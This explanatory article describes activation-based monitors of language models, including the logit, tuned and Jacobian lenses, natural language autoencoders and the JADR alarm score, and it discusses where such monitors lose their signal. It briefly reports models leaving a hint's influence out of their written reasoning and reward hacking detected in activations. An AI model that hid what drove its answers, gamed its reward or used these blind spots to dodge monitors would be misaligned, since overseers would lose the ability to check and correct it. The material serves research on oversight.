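# Monitoring language models through words decoded from their intermediate layers, and how the signal can be lost

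## What it means to monitor a model's forward pass

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating that computation, adding a fragment of text each time. During each computation, the network produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. Users never see them, but whoever runs the model can record them, and researchers have found ways to translate some of them into words.

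Some of those words name things that the model's answer leaves out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes decoding words such as *manipulation* and *fake* from activations of the company's Claude models when the visible text contained nothing like them. The obvious application is an alarm that goes off when such words appear while the model is running. How far to rely on it depends on what the decoded words are and how much they leave out.

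### One forward pass

The Anthropic paper uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model first splits the text into tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its fixed vocabulary. There are about eleven tokens here, roughly one per word. The model then assigns each token a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which at this stage encodes little more than which token it is.

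The vectors then go up through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the update at layer k as

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Here hₖ₋₁ is the vector from the layer below. Attnₖ is the attention module, which brings in information from other positions; this is how the vector at "is" gets information about webs. MLPₖ is a small network that works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Its input h′ₖ is the sum of hₖ₋₁ and the attention term. The formula omits some rescaling steps. Because layers only add, the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added, and it has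 the same number of entries at every layer.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, a fixed table with one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get one score per token. In this case "8" scores highest, and the model outputs it. The full computation from input tokens to scores is one forward pass, and a reply of three hundred tokens takes about three hundred passes.

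To reach 8, a model would naturally first work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the Anthropic researchers decoded the vectors at intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found *spider*. They then swapped the part of the activations that represents *spider* for the part that represents *ant*, leaving the rest unchanged, and the model's top answer changed to 6. Across fifty two-step prompts of this sort, the answer matching the new word became the model's top choice in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. In those trials, at least, the representation of the decoded word affected the answer.

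A readout is the ranked list of vocabulary tokens produced by decoding the activation at one layer and one position. The simplest way to get one is to apply the unembedding matrix to an activation from before the last layer.

### What a runtime monitor reads

A runtime monitor is a program that scores what a model is doing while the model is in use, and acts when the score crosses a threshold. It might cut the reply off or queue the conversation for a person to review. *Undercurrent* (2026), a software library for attaching monitors to production servers, supports inline monitors, which can abort a reply, and asynchronous monitors, which only observe. Companies already run monitors that read activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that was tested on cyberattack-related requests and informed the misuse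 monitors on public versions of Gemini.

Many monitors read text instead. The simplest ones check the model's outputs and actions, which is enough when the harm is obvious from them. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, treats this as a minimum for oversight that is not enough on its own. Many current models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the report rates this reasoning as the most informative thing a monitor can currently read.

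Written reasoning can still omit what drove the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured this gap using questions with misleading hints. A monitor reading only the answer would have missed the hint's influence in 55.4% of the cases where the model's reasoning acknowledged it. In 11.8% of all cases where the hint had an influence, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. The 11.8% figure is the usual argument for looking inside the model, but it measures only what the text left out, not whether activations would reveal it.

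For the spider prompt, a monitor of outputs gets only the token "8". A monitor of written reasoning gets nothing more, since the model answered straight away. A monitor of activations gets about eleven vectors per layer, some of which decode to *spider*. In principle, the extra information can only help. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) formalizes this by comparing the best possible monitor that sees the input and written reasoning with the best possible monitor that also sees the internal states. The gap in their accuracy depends on how much the internal states add about the behaviour in question. A real monitor has to extract that information from thousands of numbers, and it may fail.

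Activations have two practical advantages over text. They exist before the token they lead to, so a monitor could in principle raise an alarm before the harmful words appear. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found, on a single benchmark, that signs of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) often appeared in activations earlier than in final outputs. Activations would also remain available if models stopped reasoning in text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) examines experimental models that do their intermediate reasoning in continuous internal states, which leave no text to read. However, monitoring activations requires access to the model's internals and a decoder to interpret the raw numbers.

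The decoder used most often today is a trained probe, a small classifier fitted on labelled activations to detect one chosen property. The most common kind multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A word-readout monitor needs no labelled examples. It decodes activations into ranked tokens and raises an alarm when words from a chosen list, such as *illegal* or *deceive*, rank highly.

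### How well a monitor works

Jailbreaks are a natural test for monitors like these. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, for instance by making the request part of a story.

Suppose someone tests a monitor on 100 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones, and it goes off for 80 of the harmful conversations and 20 of the harmless ones. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful cases that set it off, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that set it off, is 2%. Neither number means much without the other, because a monitor that went off at random 80% of the time would have the same sensitivity. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a theoretical paper on what evaluations of AI can certify, states that a detector of hidden messages carries information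 exactly when these two rates differ.

Lowering the threshold flags more harmful cases and usually more harmless ones too. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC includes thresholds that nobody would use in practice, a monitor with a good AUC can still miss many harmful cases at the very low false-positive rate that a busy service needs.

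### The bounded legibility claim

The spider experiment supports the bounded legibility claim, which is that some internal content can be read as tokens, in some layers and contexts, and that some of it affects behaviour. In the Anthropic researchers' models, the readouts were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they showed the token about to be output. Results also vary between models. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher whom Anthropic invited to comment, accepts the paper's central finding in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* and reproduced several of its results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The results for two-step facts were less clean there, as swapping the answer directly worked better than swapping the hidden intermediate, which Nanda attributes to the facts being too easy.

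A word can also be readable in a model's intermediate layers without affecting its behaviour. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and found *Spanish* in the readouts whatever the task. Overwriting it with *French* changed the answer when they asked for the passage's language, or for a famous author who wrote in that language. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, the change made no difference, and Claude kept writing in fluent Spanish. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) describes a similar gap during training. Probes could read the internal representations it studied almost perfectly from training step 1,000, at every model size, but the same directions could be used to influence behaviour only weakly and later in training.

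A safety alarm is meant to detect harmful content, and a limited claim about that content is easily mistaken for a much stronger one. Claims about existence, coverage and robustness are different, and they justify different uses.

The existence claim is that some harmful content is readable, meaning that a decoded word sometimes names a danger or a deception that the text does not reveal. One well-checked case is enough to establish it. If it is true, readouts are worth having as a source of leads. An investigator can consult them after an odd incident, and a company can use them to pick out transcripts for people to read, as the Anthropic researchers suggest. Nanda's review similarly expects the technique to help more with generating hypotheses than with confirming them, and to produce many false positives. These uses don't require the readout to catch any particular share of harmful cases.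 A monitor that finds one in ten can still be worth running, provided it takes few resources to run and nobody assumes that the lack of a warning means nothing is wrong.

To release a model, or let a request through, because no bad word appeared in the readout, a developer needs coverage, the claim that all behaviourally relevant content is readable. If coverage holds, every harmful behaviour leaves a legible trace. Successful examples cannot establish coverage, however many there are, because a single harmful act with a clean readout refutes it. Mahran explains that if an instrument for reading a model's representations gives different readings for two inputs, the model must represent them differently. The model may also represent them differently when the readings are the same, unless the instrument loses nothing of what it reads. A list of the ten top-ranked tokens loses a great deal,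 because vast numbers of different vectors produce the same list. Coverage could still hold if what the list omits never matters to harmful behaviour, but someone would have to show this.

The Anthropic researchers found that the words account for no more than 10% of an activation's variance at any layer. A small share of the variance can have a large share of the influence, though, so this figure alone does not rule out good coverage. The researchers also split the model's representations of particular concepts into a part expressible as a few token directions and a remainder. The word-like part held only 6–7% of the variance, yet swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, against 5% for swapping the remainder. But those trials asked the model to name something, which is where word-like content is most likely to matter.

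Robustness is the claim that content which is readable now stays readable when developers retrain the model, when users bring unfamiliar inputs, or when attackers look for phrasings that don't trigger the alarm. If this is true, a company can calibrate an alarm once and expect it to stay as sensitive in use as it was in testing. Otherwise, each measurement applies only to the model and inputs that produced it, and the company has to test again after every change. Kramár and colleagues found an example of this kind of failure in trained probes, where existing designs coped badly with the move from short inputs to long ones. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists human-interpretable internal representations among the features of today's systems that future ones may lack.

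Robustness and coverage don't always go together. A readout might expose everything relevant in one model and lose half of it in the next round of training, so a clean result from before that training would provide little evidence about the updated model. Another readout might keep catching the same narrow set of cases through every update and attack. The developer could then make a firm promise about those cases but would still need another safeguard for everything else.

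## How an intermediate activation is decoded into words

Decoders range from a single matrix multiplication to a pair of specially trained language models. The simple ones produce only a list of tokens, but anyone can trace exactly how the list was computed. The most elaborate ones produce fluent sentences, many of which are false.

### The logit lens

The simplest decoder reuses the last step of the forward pass, in which the model normalizes (rescales) the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, written U below. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the same to the vector hₖ from an earlier layer k:

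scores = U · norm(hₖ)

"Logits" is the technical name for these raw scores. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities without changing their order.

The result is what the model would output if every layer after k added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, applied this method to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At the lower layers examined, the top tokens were weak continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) found a similar progression in GPT-2, a much older model. On an example sentence, the correct next token emerged roughly in the middle layers, and later layers made it more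 probable.

The logit lens assumes that all layers share the final layer's coordinates. If the direction that stands for *spider* at layer 15 is not the direction that U associates with "spider", the lens gives high scores to the wrong tokens. The assumption is reasonable near the end of the model, because layers only add to the residual stream and few additions remain, but it becomes less reasonable for earlier layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that activation statistics differ more between layers that are further apart. It also notes that for a few models, BLOOM and OPT among them, this way of decoding does not work at all.

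### The tuned lens

The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer:

scores = U · norm(Aₖhₖ + bₖ)

Here Aₖ is a matrix and bₖ a fixed vector. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers train both to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's output probabilities. They use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

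That training target is a problem because any route to the right output lowers the error, even one that skips the intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares lenses on a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars. The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100 regardless of the model's depth. The logit lens showed fragments such as *vah* and *valea* below layer 58, and *Mars* followed by *red* in the later layers. The tuned lens showed *red* from layer 38 onwards, with *Mars* only at lower ranks in some layers. In roughly the first third of the model, the learned matrix Aₖ did almost nothing, and the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of bₖ, which is the same for every input.

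The tuned lens therefore predicts the next token better than the other methods but is the least useful for finding unspoken content, because it mostly shows a monitor what is about to appear in the text.

### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The Anthropic paper introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. The lens replaces the learned correction with one calculated from the model itself. The calculation starts with a small change to the activation at layer k and position t. This change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector at t. Through attention, it can also shift the final-layer vector at every later position t′.

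If the change, δ, is small enough, the shift is very nearly proportional to it:

shift in h_final(t′) ≈ [∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₖ(t)] · δ

The term in square brackets is the Jacobian matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number of the final-layer vector changes per unit change in the j-th number of the activation.

Each prompt has a different Jacobian for every pair of positions. The J-lens uses their average, over prompts, over source positions t, and over target positions t′ that are the same as t or later:

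Jₖ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₖ(t)

The Anthropic researchers used one thousand sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. A sequence of that length has 8,256 valid pairs of positions, so the average covers about eight million Jacobians. For each sequence, they ran one backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients during training) per entry of the residual stream. Each pass covered all positions at once, so they didn't have to calculate the Jacobians one at a time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured effects on the next-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. Ten sequences were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens.

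The result is one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then finishes as the model would:

scores = U · norm(Jₖhₖ)

Applying softmax to the scores and sorting the results produces the readout. When Jₖ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the method is the same as the logit lens.

A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the entire activation, a step this derivation does not justify. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) partly justifies it. Let y be the average of the present and later final-layer vectors, treated as a function of the activation h. The matrix that predicts y from h with the least squared error is the ordinary regression slope, Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹. If activations follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the average Jacobian equals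 this slope. Real activations are not Gaussian and real layers are not linear. In the open model Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from both causes were larger in layers further from the output.

Their result complicates a contrast in the Anthropic paper, which describes the J-lens as causal and the tuned lens as correlational. In the Gaussian case, the J-lens matrix is also a regression, and differs from the tuned lens mainly in predicting final-layer vectors at all later positions rather than just the next token. But the equivalence assumes y depends on a single activation. In a real model, y also depends on other positions, and a regression would mix their influence into its estimate, while a Jacobian leaves it out.

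Experiments suggest that the J-lens finds directions the model uses. On multi-step prompts, deleting the J-lens direction for an intermediate word changed the output distribution about twice as much as deleting the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. The J-lens was also the best at recovering known intermediates on all six sets of prompts tested, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The intermediates in those prompts were single tokens, which suits any token lens. The researchers still call the logit lens very useful in practice.

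### What the averaging does

A toy model shows why the average matters. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers and the vocabulary has two tokens, "spider" and "been". The unembedding matrix scores "spider" by the first number and "been" by the second. At a middle layer, the activation is h = (1, 3).

The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 1 and "been" a score of 3, so "been" ranks first. In the J-lens example, the Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (1, 2) on prompt A, and rows (0, 1) and (1, −2) on prompt B. The average Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

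| Matrix applied to h = (1, 3) | Score for "spider" | Score for "been" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (logit lens) | 1 | 3 | been |
| Jacobian from prompt A alone | 3 | 7 | been |
| Jacobian from prompt B alone | 3 | −5 | spider |
| Average Jacobian (J-lens) | 3 | 1 | spider |

Normalization divides both scores in a row by the same number, so it doesn't change their order. With the usual root-mean-square scaling, the logit lens gives "been" a probability of about 71%, and the J-lens gives "spider" the same probability.

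In both prompts, raising the second number of the activation raises the score of "spider" by the same amount, so this effect survives averaging. The effect on "been" is strongly positive in one prompt and strongly negative in the other, so it mostly cancels. Something similar should happen in a real model. An activation that represents a spider may push the output towards "8" when the question is about legs and towards "silk" when it is about webs. Over a thousand unrelated texts, these context-specific effects should average out, leaving a general tendency to make the model more likely to say "spider".

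The Anthropic researchers tested this idea of a disposition directly. They told Claude that they might implant a thought in its activations, then added the J-lens direction for *lightning* throughout the user's message. Claude named lightning only at the point in its reply where it had to report what it had detected. Across a hundred such concepts, Claude reported the implanted one in most trials.

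Some pairs of positions contribute much more to the average than others. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each position affects itself and later positions, and found that a small fraction of the pairs accounted for most of the total effect. Many of these strong effects were on the same position or the ones just after it, and others involved a few unusually influential positions. "Disposed to say in the future" therefore often means the near future. Building the lens from only the top 10–20% of positions improved its recovery of intermediate concepts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes another refinement, which sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobians within each cluster.

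### J-space

Multiplying U by Jₖ gives a matrix with one row per token. Each row is a direction in the residual stream, called the token's J-lens vector. The inner product of this vector with the activation is the token's score before normalization. In the toy model, the vector for "spider" is (0, 1), and its inner product with the activation (1, 3) is 3. A monitor that uses only the scores of fifty listed words can therefore compute just fifty inner products, but finding a word's rank requires scores for the whole vocabulary.

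J-space is the set of activations that can be written as a weighted sum of at most a small number of J-lens vectors, usually 25, with no negative weights. Without limits on number and sign, some combination of J-lens vectors could typically reproduce any activation, because a vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. Each choice of 25 tokens defines a cone, and J-space is the union of these cones. Despite its name, it is not a vector space, since adding two of its members can give a sum that needs 50 tokens.

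The researchers added J-lens vectors to a reconstruction of the activation until the next vector improved it less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this happened at a median of about 25 vectors. This number counts tokens, and several tokens can relate to the same idea. For example, after Claude had read a list containing only the word "shark", the readout included *whale*, *fish*, *submarine* and *ocean*.

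Actual activations do not lie in J-space. An activation's J-space component is the point in J-space nearest to it, and finding that component is an alternative to ranking tokens. A ranked list tends to fill up with near-duplicates because similar tokens have similar vectors. In the sparse sum, a second vector that repeats the first adds less, so the resulting list is usually less redundant.

### How readouts change with depth

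The words a lens decodes depend heavily on the layer. In one experiment, the Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the J-lens in the middle of the word "crookedly". In the intermediate layers, the top tokens included *fruit*, *thoughts* and *imagine*, and *orange* ranked first across a range of layers. In the last few layers, the readout switched to *edly*, the fragment Claude was about to write.

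This is the general pattern. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens produces mostly noise until about layer 38 of 100, then concepts until about layer 92, then the imminent output. Several statistics show these boundaries. The top J-lens token almost never matches the model's next token in the early layers, and the match rate jumps near the end. How often the same token stays on top across neighbouring positions is near chance in the early layers, peaks in the middle and falls again when next-token prediction takes over. The transitions are more gradual in some other models. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the J-lens to study uncertainty in three models, reads each at two-thirds of its depth, for example at layer 40 of 60.

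The J-lens improves most on the logit lens in the earlier part of the concept band. On the Gemma prompt about the web-spinning animal, *J-Space* reports that *spiders* entered the J-lens readout at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. At layer 25 the readout had shifted to *legs* and *claws*. The logit lens showed nothing comparable until after layer 26.

It is an open question whether the early noise comes from the model or the lens. The error analysis by Yan and colleagues points to the lens, because a single linear map poorly approximates so many remaining layers. An experiment in the Anthropic paper suggests that something also changes in the model. The researchers replaced one word in Claude's input with a blend of two country names and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one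 country or the other and switched between them at a threshold. This measurement did not use the J-lens, but the boundary was the same. Both explanations could be partly right, so noise in an early layer is weak evidence that the layer holds nothing readable.

### Decoders that write sentences

A list of tokens does not show how they relate. *Deceive* and *user* could appear together because a model is planning to deceive a user or because it is warning a user about a scam. The list also has no single entry for a term that spans more than one token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as *prompt* and *injection*, and "blackmail" has no J-lens vector of its own because Claude's vocabulary splits it into several tokens.

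Some methods partly handle longer words. The Anthropic researchers built what they call a template lens from about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that the word would naturally complete. They then averaged the activations at the ends of those passages and applied a statistical correction to get a direction for the word. They warn that the method shares some of the tuned lens's faults. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores candidate phrases against an activation. Both methods still produce a set of separate words or phrases.

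To get sentences, researchers use a language model as the decoder. Patchscopes, which Barez and colleagues describe, inserts an activation into a new prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", at the position of the question mark, and lets the model continue. The model has never been trained on inserted activations and may distort what they contain. LatentQA addresses this by fine-tuning a model to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers. But the fine-tuned decoder can reconstruct the original model's input text and answer from that, as anyone with the transcript could. Barez and colleagues report that such failures are severe and common.

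Natural language autoencoders need neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper that Anthropic published in May 2026, train two models together. The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. It receives a prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's initial vector, and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. If V(h) is the description of activation h and R is the reconstructor, training minimizes the average of

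‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer's output is sampled text, which blocks the usual gradient calculation, so it learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward the smaller the error.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and when the researchers started from unmodified copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read snippets of text and listed what a language model would need to track to continue them. During the joint training, a penalty for drifting too far from this starting point helped keep the descriptions in ordinary English. The finished autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance in activations, compared with 30–40% after training on the summaries alone.

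The descriptions can mention things that have not yet appeared in the text. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 described a verse leading to the word "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references in the description to mouse ones, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the couplet on the new rhyme about half the time.

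### Confabulation

The same descriptions also contain made-up claims. The autoencoder's description of a passage about Korean historical records included a false claim that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Typically, as here, the theme is right and the detail is made up. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about themes were plausible given the text, compared with only 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details.

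Better reconstruction does not fix this. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description only has to contain enough information to pick out the right activation, and a false sentence can do that as well as a true one. The Alignment Forum post supports this with experiments on autoencoders trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For one autoencoder, the initial summaries were replaced with deliberately false ones. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for the normal version, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal version, plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that the last paragraph of each description usually quotes the final token correctly, which seems to be most of what the reconstructor needs. These autoencoders were small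 and far less accurate than Anthropic's, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones. They matter less than the finding that a description can support good reconstruction and still be false.

The verbalizer does use the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a verbalizer on three versions of the same model, each fine-tuned to conceal a different secret word. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each version even though all three had processed identical text, so it could not have been reconstructing the text alone.

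Two rough tests can also help separate true claims from false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims were more likely to recur in descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the second test is too noisy to judge individual claims. Both findings concern claims about the input, which anyone can check against the transcript, but a monitor would mostly care about claims that can't be checked this way, such as "the model suspects a trick". Causal tests only partly solve this problem. In one, Claude tended to give even numbers when its instructions rewarded them, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, and steering with the difference, produced more odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description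 captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit would have the same effect if Claude had only stored a copy of the instructions.

### Cost, expressiveness and grounding

| Decoder | Preparation | Work per reading | Output | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Multiply by U | Ranked tokens | Earlier layers use different coordinates |
| Tuned lens | Train a matrix and a vector per layer | One extra matrix multiplication | Ranked tokens | Skips ahead to the expected output |
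| J-lens | Average the Jacobians once per model | One extra matrix multiplication | Ranked tokens | One linear map stands in for many layers in every context |
| Natural language autoencoder | Train two language models | Generate about 500 tokens | Paragraphs | Training does not penalize false claims as such |

The more powerful the decoder, the less firmly its output is tied to what is in the activation. A lens applies a fixed matrix, so it can rank the wrong tokens but can't construct a plausible story through reasoning. A verbalizer is a complete language model and may infer things that the activation does not contain. It might also pick up information that no linear method can read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using descriptions to generate hypotheses, which slower methods can check.

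The methods differ even more in the compute they need. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage of the autoencoder's training alone took a day and a half on sixteen H100s, which are AI data-centre chips. This training doesn't always have to be repeated. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model, and that reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model tested. The compute for each reading is harder to avoid. Describing every token of a 300-token reply at a single layer would mean generating about 150,000 tokens of explanation, while the J-lens would need 300 multiplications by a stored matrix, followed by the usual unembedding.

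## From a list of words to an alarm

Decoding gives a list of words for every layer at every position, but an alarm compares a single number with a threshold. To get that number, a developer has to choose which layers and positions to read, how far down each list to look, which words to count and how to add up the counts.

### The JADR scoring rule

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) specify all of these choices in a protocol called JADR (Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition). They designed it to compare models before release, but the same score can also be used to trigger an alarm.

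After the model has processed the whole prompt and before it writes anything, the J-lens decodes the activation at the last prompt token in every layer. JADR keeps the top 100 tokens from each layer and checks them against a list of 388 words in English, Chinese and Russian, divided into six groups. The researchers froze the list before the evaluation, so they could not adjust it to suit the results.

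| Group | Words | Examples | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 170 | unsafe, illegal, cannot, apologize | Risk, illegality, refusal |
| Compliance | 47 | sure, step, guide, provide | Willingness to help |
| Evasion | 49 | bypass, conceal, loophole | Getting round a restriction |
| Softening | 16 | however, although, instead | Softened or transitional wording |
| Hedging | 22 | usually, probably, maybe | Cautious generalization |
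| Harm | 84 | weapon, malware, poison | Specific harmful methods |

The plain count for a group is the number of its words in a layer's top 100. The rank-discounted count gives each of those words a weight that depends on its rank r, and adds up the weights:

weight = 1 / log₂(r + 1)

Suppose safety words appear at ranks 1, 3 and 7 in one layer. Their weights are 1/log₂2 = 1, 1/log₂4 = 0.5 and 1/log₂8 ≈ 0.33, so the layer scores 1.83. If the same words were at ranks 50, 70 and 100, the layer would score 0.49. The plain count is 3 in both cases. A layer whose top 100 words were all safety words would score about 21.

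The prompt's score for that group is the sum of its scores across the layers. In Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model for which JADR reads 41 layers, the rank-discounted safety score averaged 121 on harmful prompts and 24 on harmless ones. The harm score averaged only 2.5 on harmful prompts and 1.0 on harmless ones. Most of the signal therefore comes from words for risk and refusal, not from the names of weapons or poisons. An alarm based on the safety score mainly detects that the model has recognized a dangerous request. These tests do not show whether the alarm would detect a harmful plan that the model formed itself.

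The choice between the two counts mattered little here, changing the AUC of the safety score by at most 0.007 for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B. Rank discounting should matter more when something pushes safety words down the list without removing them.

### How many layers and tokens to use

JADR adds up all the layers, including those whose readouts are mostly noise. In the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B, around 60–70% of the top tokens were technical markers instead of words. Prosvirnin and colleagues counted a layer as important if its AUC for the safety group differed from 0.5 by more than 0.2. 26 of Gemma's 41 layers were important, as were 12 of the 27 layers they read in the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

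Including the other layers lowered the AUC only slightly. Gemma's best single layer had an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.975 for the sum. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 0.917 and 0.895. The advantage of a single layer is probably even smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same prompts.

The alternative is to fix a band of layers in advance. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) average over layers between 45% and 90% of the model's depth, a band they chose after a pilot run. This band lies within the range where Anthropic's researchers found readable concepts in Sonnet 4.5, after the noisy early layers and before those that mostly show the next token.

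Looking further down each list helps, but the gains shrink. Gemma's best layer had an AUC of 0.921 with the top five tokens, 0.983 with 100 and 0.989 with 200. At the same lengths, Qwen3-1.7B had AUCs of 0.826, 0.917 and 0.919. A person checking readouts by eye could therefore use quite a short list, though a program would gain something from a longer one.

### Where in the conversation to read

Reading at the last prompt token lets an operator block a request before the model starts to reply. However, the activation there depends only on the prompt, so it cannot reveal anything that develops during a long answer. The alarm may also fire more readily when the model is about to refuse. Yan and colleagues found that J-lens readouts lean towards the next few tokens. At the end of a prompt, those tokens are the opening words of the reply, so if the model is about to write "I cannot", the readout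 is likely to contain words from the safety group.

Yang and colleagues instead read the first token of the reply and the points 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. This works for auditing finished replies but not for live monitoring, because nobody knows where the 25% point is until the reply is complete.

A live monitor could read every generated token, but each reading is another chance of a false alarm. With a 1% false-positive rate per token and independent errors, a harmless reply of 300 tokens would set off the alarm about 95% of the time. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so the real figure would be lower, but the developer still has to set the threshold based on the false-positive rate for whole replies. Averaging the scores over the reply avoids this problem but could dilute a brief signal.

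*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) compared several positions on small models, using a version of the JADR score with new English word lists. Mosafer set the threshold for each position so that about 5% of harmless prompts triggered the alarm. The table gives the share of plainly harmful prompts that triggered it.

| Model | Last prompt token | Highest score among the last eight prompt tokens | Average over the reply |
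|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M, trained to refuse | 20% | 27% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33% | 13% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80% | 20% | 20% |

The last prompt token was the best position for both Qwen models. Taking the highest score from eight positions gives harmless prompts more chances to score high too, which raises the threshold. All the percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on only fifteen harmful prompts. The large differences for the 1.5B model are probably real, but the small ones may be due to chance.

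### Setting the threshold

How well a threshold works depends on the harmless prompts used to set it. If those were requests for cake recipes, the alarm could appear accurate merely by reacting to violent words. The XSTest and OKTest collections include harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Prosvirnin and colleagues compared 250 prompts from XSTest and 70 from OKTest with 313 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. The safety score had an AUC of about 0.97 or higher in four of their six models.

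Mosafer added a threshold for raising an alarm, since an AUC does not provide one. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores on the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. About twelve of these prompts score above it, for a false-positive rate of 5%. The threshold has to be set separately for each model because scores differ between models. Mosafer's threshold for Gemma 2 9B was 67, while the median harmless prompt on Qwen2.5-0.5B scored only 5.84.

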